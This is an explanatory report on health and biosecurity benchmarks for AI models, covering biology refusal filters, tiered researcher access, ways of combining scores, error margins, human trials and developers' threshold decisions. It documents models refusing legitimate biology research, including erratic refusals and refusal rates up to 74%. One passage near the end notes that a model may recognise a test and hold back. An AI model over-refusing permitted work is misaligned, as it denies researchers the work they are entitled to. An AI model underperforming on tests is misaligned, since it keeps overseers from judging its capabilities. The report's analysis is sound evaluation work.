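In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter and reported that biology requests now went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Users asking about symptoms or laboratory results should have noticed the difference. But the figure doesn't measure what share of harmless requests the filter still blocked, and Anthropic gave no matching figure for hazardous requests, saying only that the filter still generally caught them. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits, so Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not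 yet use Fable 5 for their research.

Those biologists argue for access. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a post about BioSecBench-Refusal, quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who says of using leading models in May 2026, "my daily experience is one of frustration." Interviews for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* suggest that safeguards often restrict beneficial work. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers.

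In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to research how an established laboratory technique works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, answered. Quick, an expert in the subject, scored those answers between 60% and 85%. One question with one grader is too little to rank the models, but it shows a refusal that hindered a legitimate researcher. Constantinides also found the refusals erratic, since Opus rejected a basic question about DNA in the same week that it discussed more sensitive topics.

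Complaints like these come from people whose work the safeguards have interrupted, so they can't show how common the problem is. The Routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal are better evidence. Refusal rates on those tasks ranged from 7% to 74%, which suggests that how often biologists are refused depends heavily on which model they use. Wintermute and colleagues argue that no single refusal rate is correct, because a chatbot open to everyone should meet a different standard from a service for verified scientists.

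### Different access for different users

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that a safeguard based only on the text of an ambiguous request has to refuse some honest users or help some dishonest ones, because both may write the same words. Checking who the user is gives the developer more information for deciding whether to answer.

Developers have begun to vet who can use their models for biology research. When OpenAI launched its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind in April, it limited access to selected organisations (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). Organisations can also apply to use OpenAI's general models for biology through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which requires proof of identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The terms cover controls against misuse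 by insiders and require the organisation to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program similarly lets researchers apply for the advanced abilities of *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

These schemes favour people at established institutions. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a July 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports being blocked from tasks as ordinary as debugging code and says trusted access seems hard to get for individuals or people outside the United States. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, an academic accepts the need for safeguards but objects to a system that can't reliably recognise ordinary research.

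Verification also has limits. The BioTIER paper warns that users may share their credentials and that confirming someone's identity doesn't confirm their intentions. The five cases in Anthropic's report involved scientists, some of whom might well have passed an affiliation check. Verification therefore works best alongside monitoring of approved users.

Tiered access also changes how testers should score refusals. A version for verified researchers that followed the BioTIER designers' advice would decline all 249 prompts in the top tier and answer all 149 in the middle one. It would score only 63% on the combined hazardous set, less than GPT-5.5 scored in May, despite making no mistakes. To judge such a model, testers would have to report each tier separately and count answers to the middle tier as successes.

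## Combining and comparing scores across domains

Combining a benchmark's domain scores into one number requires deciding how much each domain counts. The usual methods can rank different models first from the same scores.

Pooling counts every item equally:

pooled score = items passed in all domains ÷ items in all domains

The macro-average counts every domain equally, or every benchmark in a collection:

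macro-average = sum of the domain scores ÷ number of domains

The win rate ignores the size of the scores and counts only which model did better, usually with a tie as half a win:

win rate = comparisons won ÷ (number of benchmarks × number of other models)

### How the weights change the leader on BioTIER

The table combines scores on BioTIER's 398 hazardous and 144 harmless prompts for three models and a hypothetical model that refuses every prompt. *BioTIER* reports Grok's score on the harmless prompts only as part of a range covering several models, so Grok's combined scores are also ranges.

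| Model | Hazardous declined | Harmless answered | Pooled | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% | 91.1% | 86.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95.3–97.8% | 84.2–84.9% | 87.8–89.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 98–100% | 59–60% | 72–73% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 73.4% | 50% |

Sonnet leads Grok by more than six points when all prompts are pooled, but Grok leads by one to three points when the hazardous and harmless prompts get equal weight. Sonnet is 16.2 points better than Grok on the hazardous prompts and 19.0 to 21.5 points worse on the harmless ones, so it comes first only if the hazardous prompts carry more than about 54% to 57% of the weight. Pooling gives them 73% because there are more of them. Pooling also ranks the model that refuses everything above Gemini.

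Equal weights avoid that result, but they also depend on how the designers divided the subject. Counting BioTIER's three tiers equally would give the two hazardous tiers two-thirds of the weight and probably rank Sonnet first again. Weighting by real traffic, which is nearly all harmless, would favour Grok, while weighting by the damage a bad answer could do would favour Sonnet.

With two sets of prompts, averaging the scores with equal weight ranks models in the same order as Youden's J, the measure used in RefusalBench, because the average equals (1 + J) ÷ 2. Weidener and colleagues also found that Grok 4.20 ranked first by J on different prompts, so its good result here is less likely to be specific to BioTIER.

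The reversal didn't last, because Grok's score on the hazardous prompts fell to 68.0% in July. That would have put its equal-weights score between 81% and 84%, below Sonnet's score from April. SecureBio did not rerun Sonnet in July, so the two results come from different months.

### Win rate against average score in MedHELM

The MedHELM preprint by Bedi and colleagues reports both a win rate and a macro-average over its 35 benchmarks. Results for six of the nine models are enough to show where these two measures disagree.

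| Model | Win rate | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| o3-mini | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.39 | 0.71 |

DeepSeek R1 has the highest win rate, but o3-mini has the highest average score. The order of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini also depends on which measure is used, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o have the same average score but quite different win rates.

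Adding models to a comparison can change how two others rank by win rate, even if their own scores stay the same. In an invented example, model X scores 80, 80 and 50 on three tests, and model Y scores 78, 78 and 90. X wins two of the three comparisons, but Y has the higher average, 82 to 70. If two more models are added that score 70 on every test, X's win rate stays at 0.67, while Y's rises from 0.33 to 0.78. Y moves ahead because it beats the new models on every test, while X loses to them on the third.

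A model's win rate depends on which other models it is compared with, so win rates from different groups of models can't be compared. A win rate also counts a one-point lead the same as a 40-point lead. An average score reflects the size of the lead, but the benchmarks with the widest spread of scores then affect the ranking most, and that spread may come from a strict scoring rule.

MedHELM attributes o3-mini's high average to its results in clinical decision support. That category supplied ten of the 35 benchmarks, which gave it 29% of the weight, compared with 20% if the five categories had counted equally. R1's lead of 0.02 in win rate is no more reliable, because each model took part in 280 comparisons and the gap amounts to only about six of them. These results suggest that the two models were about equally good overall and that o3-mini was better at decision support.

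Combining results from several leaderboards can also count the same evidence more than once. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) compared the question sets behind four medical leaderboards. PubMedQA, which asks yes-no-maybe questions about research abstracts, was in all four, and three other sets were each in three. A model that comes first on several of these leaderboards may have done well on the same few question sets each time.

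### Why 60% in health and 60% in biosecurity are not equal

All these methods treat a percentage point as the same amount everywhere. Across health and biosecurity, it isn't.

| Test | Score from guessing | Useful comparison | What a score of 60% would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealthBench, multiple choice | 14% | 88% for non-specialists with a search engine | Poor knowledge of public guidance |
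| HealthBench | No fixed level | 13% for physicians writing without AI | A good score, though the rubrics reward thoroughness |
| WMDP-Bio | 25% | Lower can be the goal | Some knowledge related to hazards |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Under 7% | About 22% for virologists | Troubleshooting well above the average expert |
| BioTIER, hazardous prompts declined | Depends on the model's habits | Over 95% for the strictest models | Weak safeguards |

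Correcting for guessing removes one of the differences:

corrected score = (score − guessing score) ÷ (100% − guessing score)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 60% becomes 53% on PubHealthBench and 47% on WMDP-Bio. On both tests, a corrected score of zero is what guessing would earn on average, but the correction does not account for differences in question difficulty.

A higher score is better on a health benchmark but worse on a hazardous-knowledge benchmark, and arithmetic can't fix this difference. If a tester subtracted each hazardous-knowledge score from 100%, a model that knew no biology would get a perfect score for biosecurity.

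### Putting scores on a common scale

Comparing a model with experts gives its score some meaning outside the test, but that meaning depends on who the experts were and how they worked. PubHealthBench's baseline comes from non-specialists who had a search engine, while the virology test's baseline comes from trained scientists under all-or-nothing scoring. Because these baselines are quite different, the size of a model's lead over one group is a poor guide to its lead over the other.

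Standardised scores compare models with one another instead:

standardised score = (model's score − mean of all models) ÷ standard deviation of all models

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. The next table applies the formula to six models. The scores are those OpenAI published when it launched GPT-6 Astra, except that Astra's health score is the later, corrected one. The general measure is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models.

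| Model | Intelligence Index | Standardised | HealthBench Professional | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | −0.32 | 64.7 | +1.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | −0.45 | 60.5 | +0.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | +1.60 | 58.1 | −0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | +0.06 | 60.9 | +0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | +0.49 | 56.4 | −0.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.7 | −1.38 | 52.1 | −1.55 |

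Standardised scores show that Astra is well above the group's average in health and slightly below it on the general index, which is hard to see from the raw scores of 64.7 and 61.2. But standardised scores depend on which models are in the group. Without Gemini, Opus 5's standardised health score would drop from −0.55 to −1.18. Standardised scores also don't measure whether the group as a whole is safe, since the best of six dangerous models would still score high.

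Statistical models from exam research, known as item response theory, go further by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the idea to whole benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, then finds the values that best fit the published scores:

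expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If the slope is 1, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model one unit better should score 73%. On a benchmark three units easier, the same two models should score 95% and 98%. The method therefore treats a three-point gain near the top of an easy test as equal to a 23-point gain on a harder one. It can also place two models that took different benchmarks on the same scale, as long as other models' scores link the two sets of benchmarks.

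The index assumes that one kind of ability explains the scores. If a model is unusually good at health for its general level, the index treats the difference as error, although a hospital would want to know about it. Refusal tests fit this assumption even less well, because a more capable model doesn't necessarily decline hazardous requests more often.

This matters when people use a general index to settle a question about biology. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best freely downloadable (open) models were about four months behind the best closed ones. SecureBio uses this estimate to argue that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical protection while capable open models remain permissive. The argument is plausible, but it assumes the gap is about as short in hazardous biology as it is in general. Testing that assumption would require comparing open and closed models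 on biology tests. OpenAI has its own version of the index, which Mowshowitz covers in a review of the GPT-6.2 system card, and using it for a single domain calls for the same caution.

### Comparing two published scores

Even two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. In its launch post of September 3, 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional, 2.9 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench values in the system card to correct what it called a "misconfiguration". The revision raised Astra's score on HealthBench Professional to 64.7% and its lead over Sol to 4.2 points, although neither model had changed. OpenAI didn't specify in the change log which setting was wrong, so outsiders can't judge whether a similar fault affected other scores.

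Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that competitors' scores on HealthBench Professional had already risen, from 56.6% to 58.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 54.5% to 56.4% for Claude Opus 5. If Astra's score was 63.4% in all of those copies, its lead over Fable 5.1 fell from 6.8 points to 5.3 and then rose to 6.6 after the correction. Forlini writes that developers usually take rivals' scores from public leaderboards. For this benchmark, though, OpenAI tested the Claude models itself, so changes in its set-up could have caused the revisions.

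An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Astra's gain over Sol is about that size. Some of the revisions favoured OpenAI, but others raised Claude's scores in health, so the revisions are poor evidence that OpenAI was adjusting its health results to look better.

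Before comparing two scores, a reader can check the settings below. The examples for reasoning effort and tools come from Forlini's article and concern cybersecurity and puzzle-solving, but the same settings matter in health and biology.

| What to check | Example of the difference it can make |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version | GPT-6 Astra scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional and 58.3 on the original HealthBench |
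| Grader | o3 scored 0.60 on HealthBench in OpenAI's test and 0.51 in a rerun with another grader and fewer conversations |
| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a cybersecurity test, or 11.5% at an effort level that customers cannot buy |
| Tools and surrounding software | GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with a more powerful set-up |
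| Safeguards | Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 45.5% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts in May and 73.5% in July, after a filter appeared |
| Length adjustment | GPT-6 Astra scores 68.2 on HealthBench Professional before the adjustment and 64.7 after it |

Scores from the same table are usually safer to compare than scores from different documents. OpenAI warns in the September card that results in earlier cards are generally not comparable with its new ones, because its graders, policies and test sets change. But the launch post reports each model's highest score at any level of effort, so even scores in the same table may come from very different amounts of computing.

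Some of this would be easy for developers to fix. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the Astra card didn't even give the number of items in OpenAI's hallucination test, which readers need to work out a margin of error.

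### Confidence intervals when questions belong together

The usual margin of error assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence. For a score p on n questions marked right or wrong, the calculation is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

Questions that share a patient, a document or a laboratory scenario break that assumption, as NOHARM's variants of each case do.

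*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a clustered standard error for tests with grouped questions. The calculation includes every pair of questions in the same group and widens the interval if models tend to get both right or both wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 points to 1.34.

For groups of equal size, a shortcut gives nearly the same answer. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing models' cultural values, sets out the formula:

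design effect = 1 + ρ × (questions per group − 1)

Here ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. Suppose a health benchmark has 60 patient stories with five questions each, ρ is 0.5 and a model scores 70%. The design effect is 3, so the 300 questions are as informative as 100 independent ones, and the interval should be 70% ± 9 points instead of ± 5.

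BioTIER's harmless prompts show how much the choice can matter. They cover 24 themes with six prompts each, and SecureBio ran every prompt ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 33 of the 144 prompts. It consistently refused five of the six prompts in each of two themes, and none in ten others.

| What counts as independent evidence | Number | Approximate margin of error for Sonnet's harmless score |
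|---|---|---|
| Each reply | 1,440 | ±2 points |
| Each prompt | 144 | ±7 points |
| Each theme | 24 | ±11 points |

The first margin is wrong because it treats ten replies to one prompt as ten different tests. Miller's formulas show that repeated runs reduce only the error that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. In an example where question difficulty varies evenly, four runs halve the squared error, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

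The choice between prompts and themes depends on what the reader wants to know. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for clustering depends on how researchers sampled the items, not just on whether results within a group are alike. If the reader wants to know how Sonnet would handle new prompts on the same 24 themes, the themes are fixed and ±7 points is, if anything, too wide. For other harmless subjects in biology, the themes are the sample and ±11 is closer, though probably still too narrow, since clustered errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups.

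On the wider view, uncertainty in Sonnet's harmless score alone makes its equal-weights average uncertain by about five points either way. Grok's lead of one to three points is well within that margin. The pooled lead depends much less on the harmless prompts and is harder to attribute to chance.

A comparison of two models can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest if both took the same questions. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question first, because questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. The standard error of the gap is then:

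√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

When two models answer the same questions, the margin of error on the gap between their scores depends on each model's standard error and on how strongly their scores on those questions are correlated. If both standard errors are 3 points and the correlation is 0.5, the 95% margin is ±5.9 points. Treating the two results as unrelated would widen it to ±8.3, and a real lead of seven points would fall within the margin. Readers can't calculate the correlation from published totals, so developers would need to release question-level results or at least the correlation.

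### Do domain scores add anything to a general score?

Some evidence from 2025 suggests that one general ability explains results across domains, in which case testers could save money by measuring it once. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini led most of MedHELM's categories, and in RAND's tests of laboratory instructions, Persaud and colleagues found that models with better general reasoning tended to do better. However, both studies covered models of very different ability. A weak model is usually weak at everything, which produces a strong correlation even if the leading models have specialities.

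In newer results, however, two leading models with the same general score differ on several health and biology tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both score 61 on its general index. But Astra scores 4.2 points higher on HealthBench Professional and 4.8 points higher on GeneBench Pro, a genetics test, while the two models are almost level on LifeSciBench, another biology test. In SecureBio's biosecurity results, Astra scored 14 points higher than Sol at rebuilding biological AI tools and six points lower on rare biological knowledge.

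Across the six models in the standardised table, the correlation between the general index and HealthBench Professional is only 0.21. Without Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is last on both, it is −0.64, so among the other five, models with higher general scores tended to do worse in health. Six models are far too few for a firm estimate, and models from the same company are not independent. *GYROval* warns that even panels of 11 to 20 models produce more false positives than standard tests allow for. The pattern may also have more to do with companies than with health, because the two OpenAI models do relatively well on HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI wrote.

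Refusal scores add the most information beyond general ability. No measure of general ability could have predicted GPT-5.5's 15-point fall on BioTIER's hazardous prompts between May and July. SecureBio analyzed the refusals of 52 models using principal component analysis, which looks for the patterns behind most of the differences between models. A general readiness to refuse accounted for 61% of the variation. Another 10% reflected which prompts the models refused, so two models with similar refusal rates can frustrate different users. Anthropic's models, for example, were more likely than others to decline conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

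OpenAI reports a link between scores on HealthBench Professional and on its private health tests, but we lack evidence on whether that link holds among models with the same general score. If it does, that would be good evidence that HealthBench Professional measures something specific to health.

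## Deciding what the scores mean for patients and for misuse risk

A benchmark score describes a model's answers, but a hospital needs to know whether patients will do better, and a biosecurity team needs to know whether an attack has become more likely. For an answer to improve a patient's health, the patient has to give the model the right information, understand the reply and act on it, and the action has to help. To carry out an attack, someone has to get past the safeguards, find equipment and materials, and do the physical work. Researchers have tested some of these steps with people, and the models helped them much less than one would expect from the scores.

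### Members of the public with a medical problem

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems that someone might have at home, drawn from ten scenarios written by doctors. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each group gave 600 responses.

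The models named conditions very well when given the full scenario directly, but the answers participants wrote down after using the models were much less accurate.

| Stage | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, reading the full scenario | 91–99% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from people giving the model incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began this way. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The rest came after the model had made a good suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were relevant. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39% were relevant, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant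 suggestions.

The control group's odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times those of the people using models. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing the right place to go for care, which usually matters more to a patient than naming the illness. Across all groups, about 43% of these choices were right. The models alone were right only 56% of the time, so weak advice was part of the problem as well as poor communication.

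Exam scores did not predict this well. Bean and colleagues collected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients were not much better predictors. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and it did well on different scenarios than people did. This is a reason to check the simulated users in mental health tests against real conversations, although those tests score the model's replies, not the user's decisions.

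The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. A newer model could recover much of the missing information by asking better questions, a skill that HealthBench's context-seeking theme tests. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but say it's unclear whether users would benefit. Their results don't establish whether today's chatbots help patients, but they show that a licensing-exam score is poor evidence that a chatbot will.

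### Two comparisons of tools for doctors

Doctors know what information to give a model, so benchmark scores might be a better guide for them. In a June 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Oermann and colleagues compared general-purpose models with two specialised clinical tools. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on 500 items from each of two benchmarks.

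| Tool | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions on MedQA. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger, but those scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's own, in which the newer GPT-6 Astra scored only 58.3. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that peer reviewers also worried that the general models had seen the benchmark answers in training.

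Oermann and colleagues responded by adding 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three clinicians assessed each response without knowing which tool had written it. The general models again did better, and the specialised tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search. Two outside experts told Spichak that this was the most compelling part of the study. One of them, the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, also thought the method would favour general models because they write more fluently.

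OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann stood by the study and its disclosures. UpToDate objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the sample because the researchers had released only some of the 100 questions.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) soon reported the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 practising physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users. Each physician judged questions in their own specialty without knowing which tool had written each answer. The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a tool won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21.

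OpenEvidence also led on 187 HealthBench questions, though by a smaller margin, so its lead can't be explained entirely by the use of questions from its own platform, which might suit it. When Feng and colleagues had language models judge the same pairs as the physicians, the models generally chose the same winner but disagreed about the other places. The use of automated graders in the *Nature Medicine* study therefore doesn't fully explain the conflict either. The later study used newer GPT and Claude models but the same version of Gemini, and OpenEvidence may have changed too. Length also mattered, since every tool did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

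Spichak reports that OpenEvidence helped develop and run the data collection and paid the physicians, though none of the researchers work for the company. About half the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence also won among those without accounts, but by a smaller margin. Both studies face serious objections, so neither is a good basis for choosing a tool. A hospital would learn more from a blinded comparison on its own doctors' questions, though that would still measure doctors' preferences, not patients' health.

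### A trial in working clinics

Trials in real care are rare, and Basu (2026) describes the existing ones as narrow. One of the largest, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), covered 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners who provide much of the country's primary care, to use a tool built on GPT-4o, and another 51 to work without it. The tool read the notes as the clinician typed, offered suggestions, and showed a green, yellow or red signal to indicate how serious any possible problems were.

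The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care or a missed diagnosis. It happened to 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

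Expert reviewers looked at 2,000 of the clinicians' notes, and the odds that a note contained an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes without changing the care they gave, which may explain some of this improvement. The trial found no clear difference in whether they prescribed antibiotics correctly.

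As in the British study, good advice went unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red alert and rated its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases, and the experts judged that the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified in 72%.

Even if everyone had followed the tool, it might have had little measurable effect. Many patients in primary care get better anyway, as co-author Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but detecting a modest change in hospital admissions or deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

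This also limits what the trial can show about safety. Only 31 patients in the analysis died or were admitted to hospital, 14 with the tool and 17 without, which is compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds of death or admission to a near doubling. Reviewers linked none of these deaths or admissions to the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues call it safe in their summary, but they acknowledge later in the paper that the absence of a difference isn't evidence of equal safety.

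An earlier review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found more mixed results in 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Physicians found actively harmful advice in 115 of the records, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 other cases, the tool fully removed a risk from the clinician's original plan. A benchmark that scored only the model's advice would not have measured how often clinicians adopted harmful advice or how often the tool removed risks from their plans.

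### Novices in a laboratory

The closest equivalent in biosecurity is a trial of whether models help beginners with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. Participants attempted five kinds of task over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, from measuring liquids to growing cells, without instructions or human help. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence meant to represent work of biosecurity concern.

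| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant, nor was the difference on any single task across all participants. Among regular attenders, the difference on the cell-growing task was significant, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. But this was one of many comparisons, so the result could be due to chance.

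There were other signs of modest help. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. These are not 21 independent results, because someone who gets stuck early also misses every later step in that task. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished.

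The effect was small even though several of these models had beaten experts on laboratory benchmarks. One possible reason is that specialists write benchmark questions, and they know what to ask and which details matter. A beginner may not know this, and may also fail to notice a wrong answer. On one task, the models often gave incorrect technical details. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

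The trial was in some ways easier than an attacker's work would be, because it supplied an equipped laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and more experience. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models. The funders had no control over the design, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

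The most common reply to the trial is that models have improved since. Participants got GPT-5 only in the last weeks, and nobody had anything newer than Claude Opus 4.1. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that agents may increasingly coordinate specialised biological software through a whole project, from planning to laboratory automation, which participants in the trial had to do themselves.

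Hong and colleagues agree that their results shouldn't serve as a worst-case estimate. But the reply shows only that the old result may not apply to new models, not that beginners now succeed. In 2025, models that scored well above experts gave little practical help, so higher scores on similar tests are weak evidence that this has changed. Repeating the trial with current models and agents would provide better evidence.

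### Why ruling a danger out takes more evidence

A repeat of the trial would also need to be larger. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For an 80% chance, it would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

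A small trial is therefore much better at revealing a large effect than at ruling one out. Suppose someone thinks models are equally likely to double a beginner's odds of success or to make no difference, and the trial has a 5% chance of a false alarm. That person should update as follows.

| Trial's chance of detecting a real doubling | Belief in the doubling after a significant result | Belief in the doubling after no significant result |
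|---|---|---|
| 36% | 88% | 40% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% |

A significant result from either trial is persuasive, but a non-significant result from the smaller one only lowers the person's belief from 50% to 40%.

The same problem affects tests without human participants. If a model completes a dangerous task once, under conditions that exclude memorisation and shortcuts, it can do the task. If it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly, given it the wrong tools or chosen the wrong task. It may also have recognised the test and held back. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's system card reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. To rule out a capability, testers have to show that all these explanations are unlikely.

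Developers of health tools face a similar difficulty when they claim that a product does no harm, as the Kenyan trial shows. They can stop testing for benefit once they find it, but to claim safety they need to have looked hard enough for rare harms.

### How developers reach a threshold decision

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two thresholds for biology. The lower ones, OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1, concern help with known kinds of threat, while the higher ones, Critical and CB-2, concern help with new kinds. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* describes a model at CB-2 as able to replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need.

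OpenAI and Anthropic have reached similar conclusions. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol High, but not Critical, for biology and chemistry. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Also in November 2026, it judged that its stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2 either.

Google sets an early-warning level below its threshold. In August 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached that level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and it added safeguards as a precaution while it investigated further. That judgement is much older than the other two and concerns a model that Google has since replaced, so it provides little evidence about whether the three companies would now rate the same model alike.

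No score triggers these decisions automatically. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists the main types of evidence Anthropic used for biology: attempts by experts to misuse the model, trials of whether it helped people write plans, and automated tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, MCNAIR's review of the public evidence found that most of the case for "not crossed" came from exercises with people, in which the model did not show enough strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or reliable technical guidance. The newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May.

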